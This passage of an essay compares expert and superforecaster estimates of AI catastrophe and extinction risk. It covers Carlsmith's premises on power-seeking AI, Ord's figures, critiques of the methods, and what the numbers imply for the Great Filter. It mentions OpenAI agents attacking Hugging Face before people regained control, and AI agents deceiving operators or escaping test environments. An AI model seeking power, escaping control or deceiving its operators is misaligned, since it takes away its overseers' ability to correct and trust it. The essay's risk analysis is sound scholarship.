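In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, to forecast several threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the results for AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 percent. For a catastrophe, defined as the death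 of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.1 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI specialists.

Months of discussion did not close the gap between the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates. Specialists know more about AI, but people who fear it are also more likely to become specialists in its risks. Superforecasters rely more on how often comparable things have happened before, which works well except when something unprecedented happens.

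Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes, and specialists 24.6 percent.

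This counts against the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk to the extent that it assumed slow progress. It probably did in part, since they gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists, compared with the specialists' 9 percent. But AI can improve quickly and still be safe. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. More accurate forecasters did not consistently rate existential risks higher or lower than less accurate ones did.

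The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has published mainly on how fast AI will advance and spread. Its median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, but predicts much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The experts also disagree widely with each other. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less.

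The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, gives no probability of catastrophe. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, AI at the time lacked the abilities to cause this but was improving in relevant ways. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although people regained control of them.

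Estimates are much higher, even over much shorter periods, when the definition of catastrophe includes less severe harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so a large financial crash with no deaths would count.

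| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 experts, late 2025 | over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| AI specialists, 2022 | a tenth of humanity dead | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | a tenth of humanity dead | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | no date | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 3% |
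| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

None of these rows gives the probability of an irrecoverable collapse. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would count in the second and third rows, but civilization could well recover from it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Most survey respondents give a single number without explaining it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith explained how he reached his in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021. He split the danger into six premises and estimated how likely each was to be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

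| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands its strategic situation. | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy it. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would do so but still looks attractive to deploy. | 40% |
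| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The product is sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 percent. Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise's probability is 30, 40 or 50 percent.

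Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to give too low a result. To estimate the fifth premise, for example, one has to imagine a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage and consider what else must be true of that world. People tend to picture today's world instead and give every stage a cautious, middling probability. But damage on that scale could also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The list also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as a war or a pandemic that people cause with AI's help.

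David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the figures are far too high. Carlsmith's case relies on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad thinks does little to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad was also one of the reviewers, and his own estimate was 0.00002 percent, or 1 in 5 million. Soares's was over 77 percent, nearly four million times as high. Carlsmith's method makes it easier to see which premise two people disagree about, but it hasn't brought them any closer to agreement.

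### Numbers nobody can check

Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* (2020) are probably the most famous in the field. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. He gave 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's 1 in 6 estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent dystopias and unrecoverable collapses. They note that his figure for AI drew on a survey of machine-learning researchers, so it doesn't independently confirm what such surveys find.

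They object mainly to the method. Definitions such as the loss of "a large fraction of expected value" don't specify how large the loss must be or how sure anyone must be that it is permanent, so it is unclear how two researchers could reach the same answer or how anyone could tell whether Ord's estimate was accurate. A precise-looking number also makes what is largely personal judgement seem scientifically authoritative.

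Cremer and Kemp think this favours speculative dangers over familiar ones. Researchers have a lot of data on climate change, which limits the scenarios they can propose. Nobody has data on a superintelligence, so nobody can rule out the ways it might kill everyone. RAND's finding that extinction by AI could not be ruled out does not show how likely it is. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that looks for one hazard able to kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much a given process adds to the overall risk in a world with particular weaknesses. Their warning also applies to the search for a Great Filter, since that is a search for a hazard that kills everybody on nearly every planet.

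Time will not settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1 percent. If humanity is still here in ten years, the second forecast fits better, but only by

0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11

which is barely evidence at all. If humanity is gone, nobody will be left to give the first forecaster credit. Early warning signs could be a better test, since forecasters can say in advance how often AI agents will deceive their operators or escape a test environment, and be wrong in public within a year.

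These objections undermine confidence in the numbers, low ones included. Thorstad's 1 in 5 million has no better track record than Irving's coin toss.

### What a filter would need

These estimates are so far below what a Great Filter would require that most disputes over method hardly affect the comparison. For this comparison, each estimate can be treated as the share of AI-building civilizations that AI destroys, with each civilization's outcome independent of the others.

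| Share destroyed by AI | Survivors out of 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, extinction) | 99.6 million |
| 10% (AI researchers, median) | 90 million |
| 50% (Irving) | 50 million |
| 77% (Soares) | 23 million |
| 99% | 1 million |
| 99.9999% | 100 |
| 99.999999% | 1 |

Carlsmith's estimate is harder to apply here because it includes a 48 percent chance that his first two premises don't both hold by 2070, and a filter has no such deadline. If we assume both premises hold, his other four give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, which again leaves about 90 million civilizations.

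A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent might believe that AI ruins one civilization in ten. Or the researcher might be 90 percent sure that AI is manageable everywhere and 10 percent sure that it ruins practically everyone who builds it. Out of 100 million civilizations, 90 million would survive in the first case, while either nearly all or almost none would survive in the second. The surveys didn't distinguish between these views.

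These estimates limit the probability that researchers can consistently give to AI being the Great Filter. Someone who gives humanity a 90 percent chance of surviving can put at most about 10 percent on AI destroying nearly every civilization, unless they think humanity is unusually lucky or careful. That 10 percent also includes takeovers by an AI that goes on to expand through space, which would not explain why we see no sign of other civilizations.

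Even a modest risk could act as a filter if it persisted. If Ord's 1 in 6 risk applied every century, only one of 100 million civilizations would remain after about 10,000 years, though that would give them a long time to launch probes. Ord expects the risk to fall if humanity survives the present period.

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad examines what follows if it doesn't fall. With a constant risk r per century, the expected number of further centuries is

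(1 − r) / r

which is five when r is 1 in 6. Removing the whole of this century's risk would then add only one century on average, because the next is just as dangerous. Thorstad uses this to argue that pessimism about the risk weakens the case for spending heavily to reduce it, unless the danger is about to pass. If it is about to pass, however, a figure like Ord's is much too low to account for the silence.

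Thorstad's argument is about how much the far future should count, but the case for caution doesn't depend on that. The superforecasters' estimate, the lowest in the table, is a 0.38 percent chance of human extinction. With more than eight billion people alive, that amounts to about 31 million expected deaths. The same risk would leave 99.6 million of Garrett's civilizations free to spread through space.
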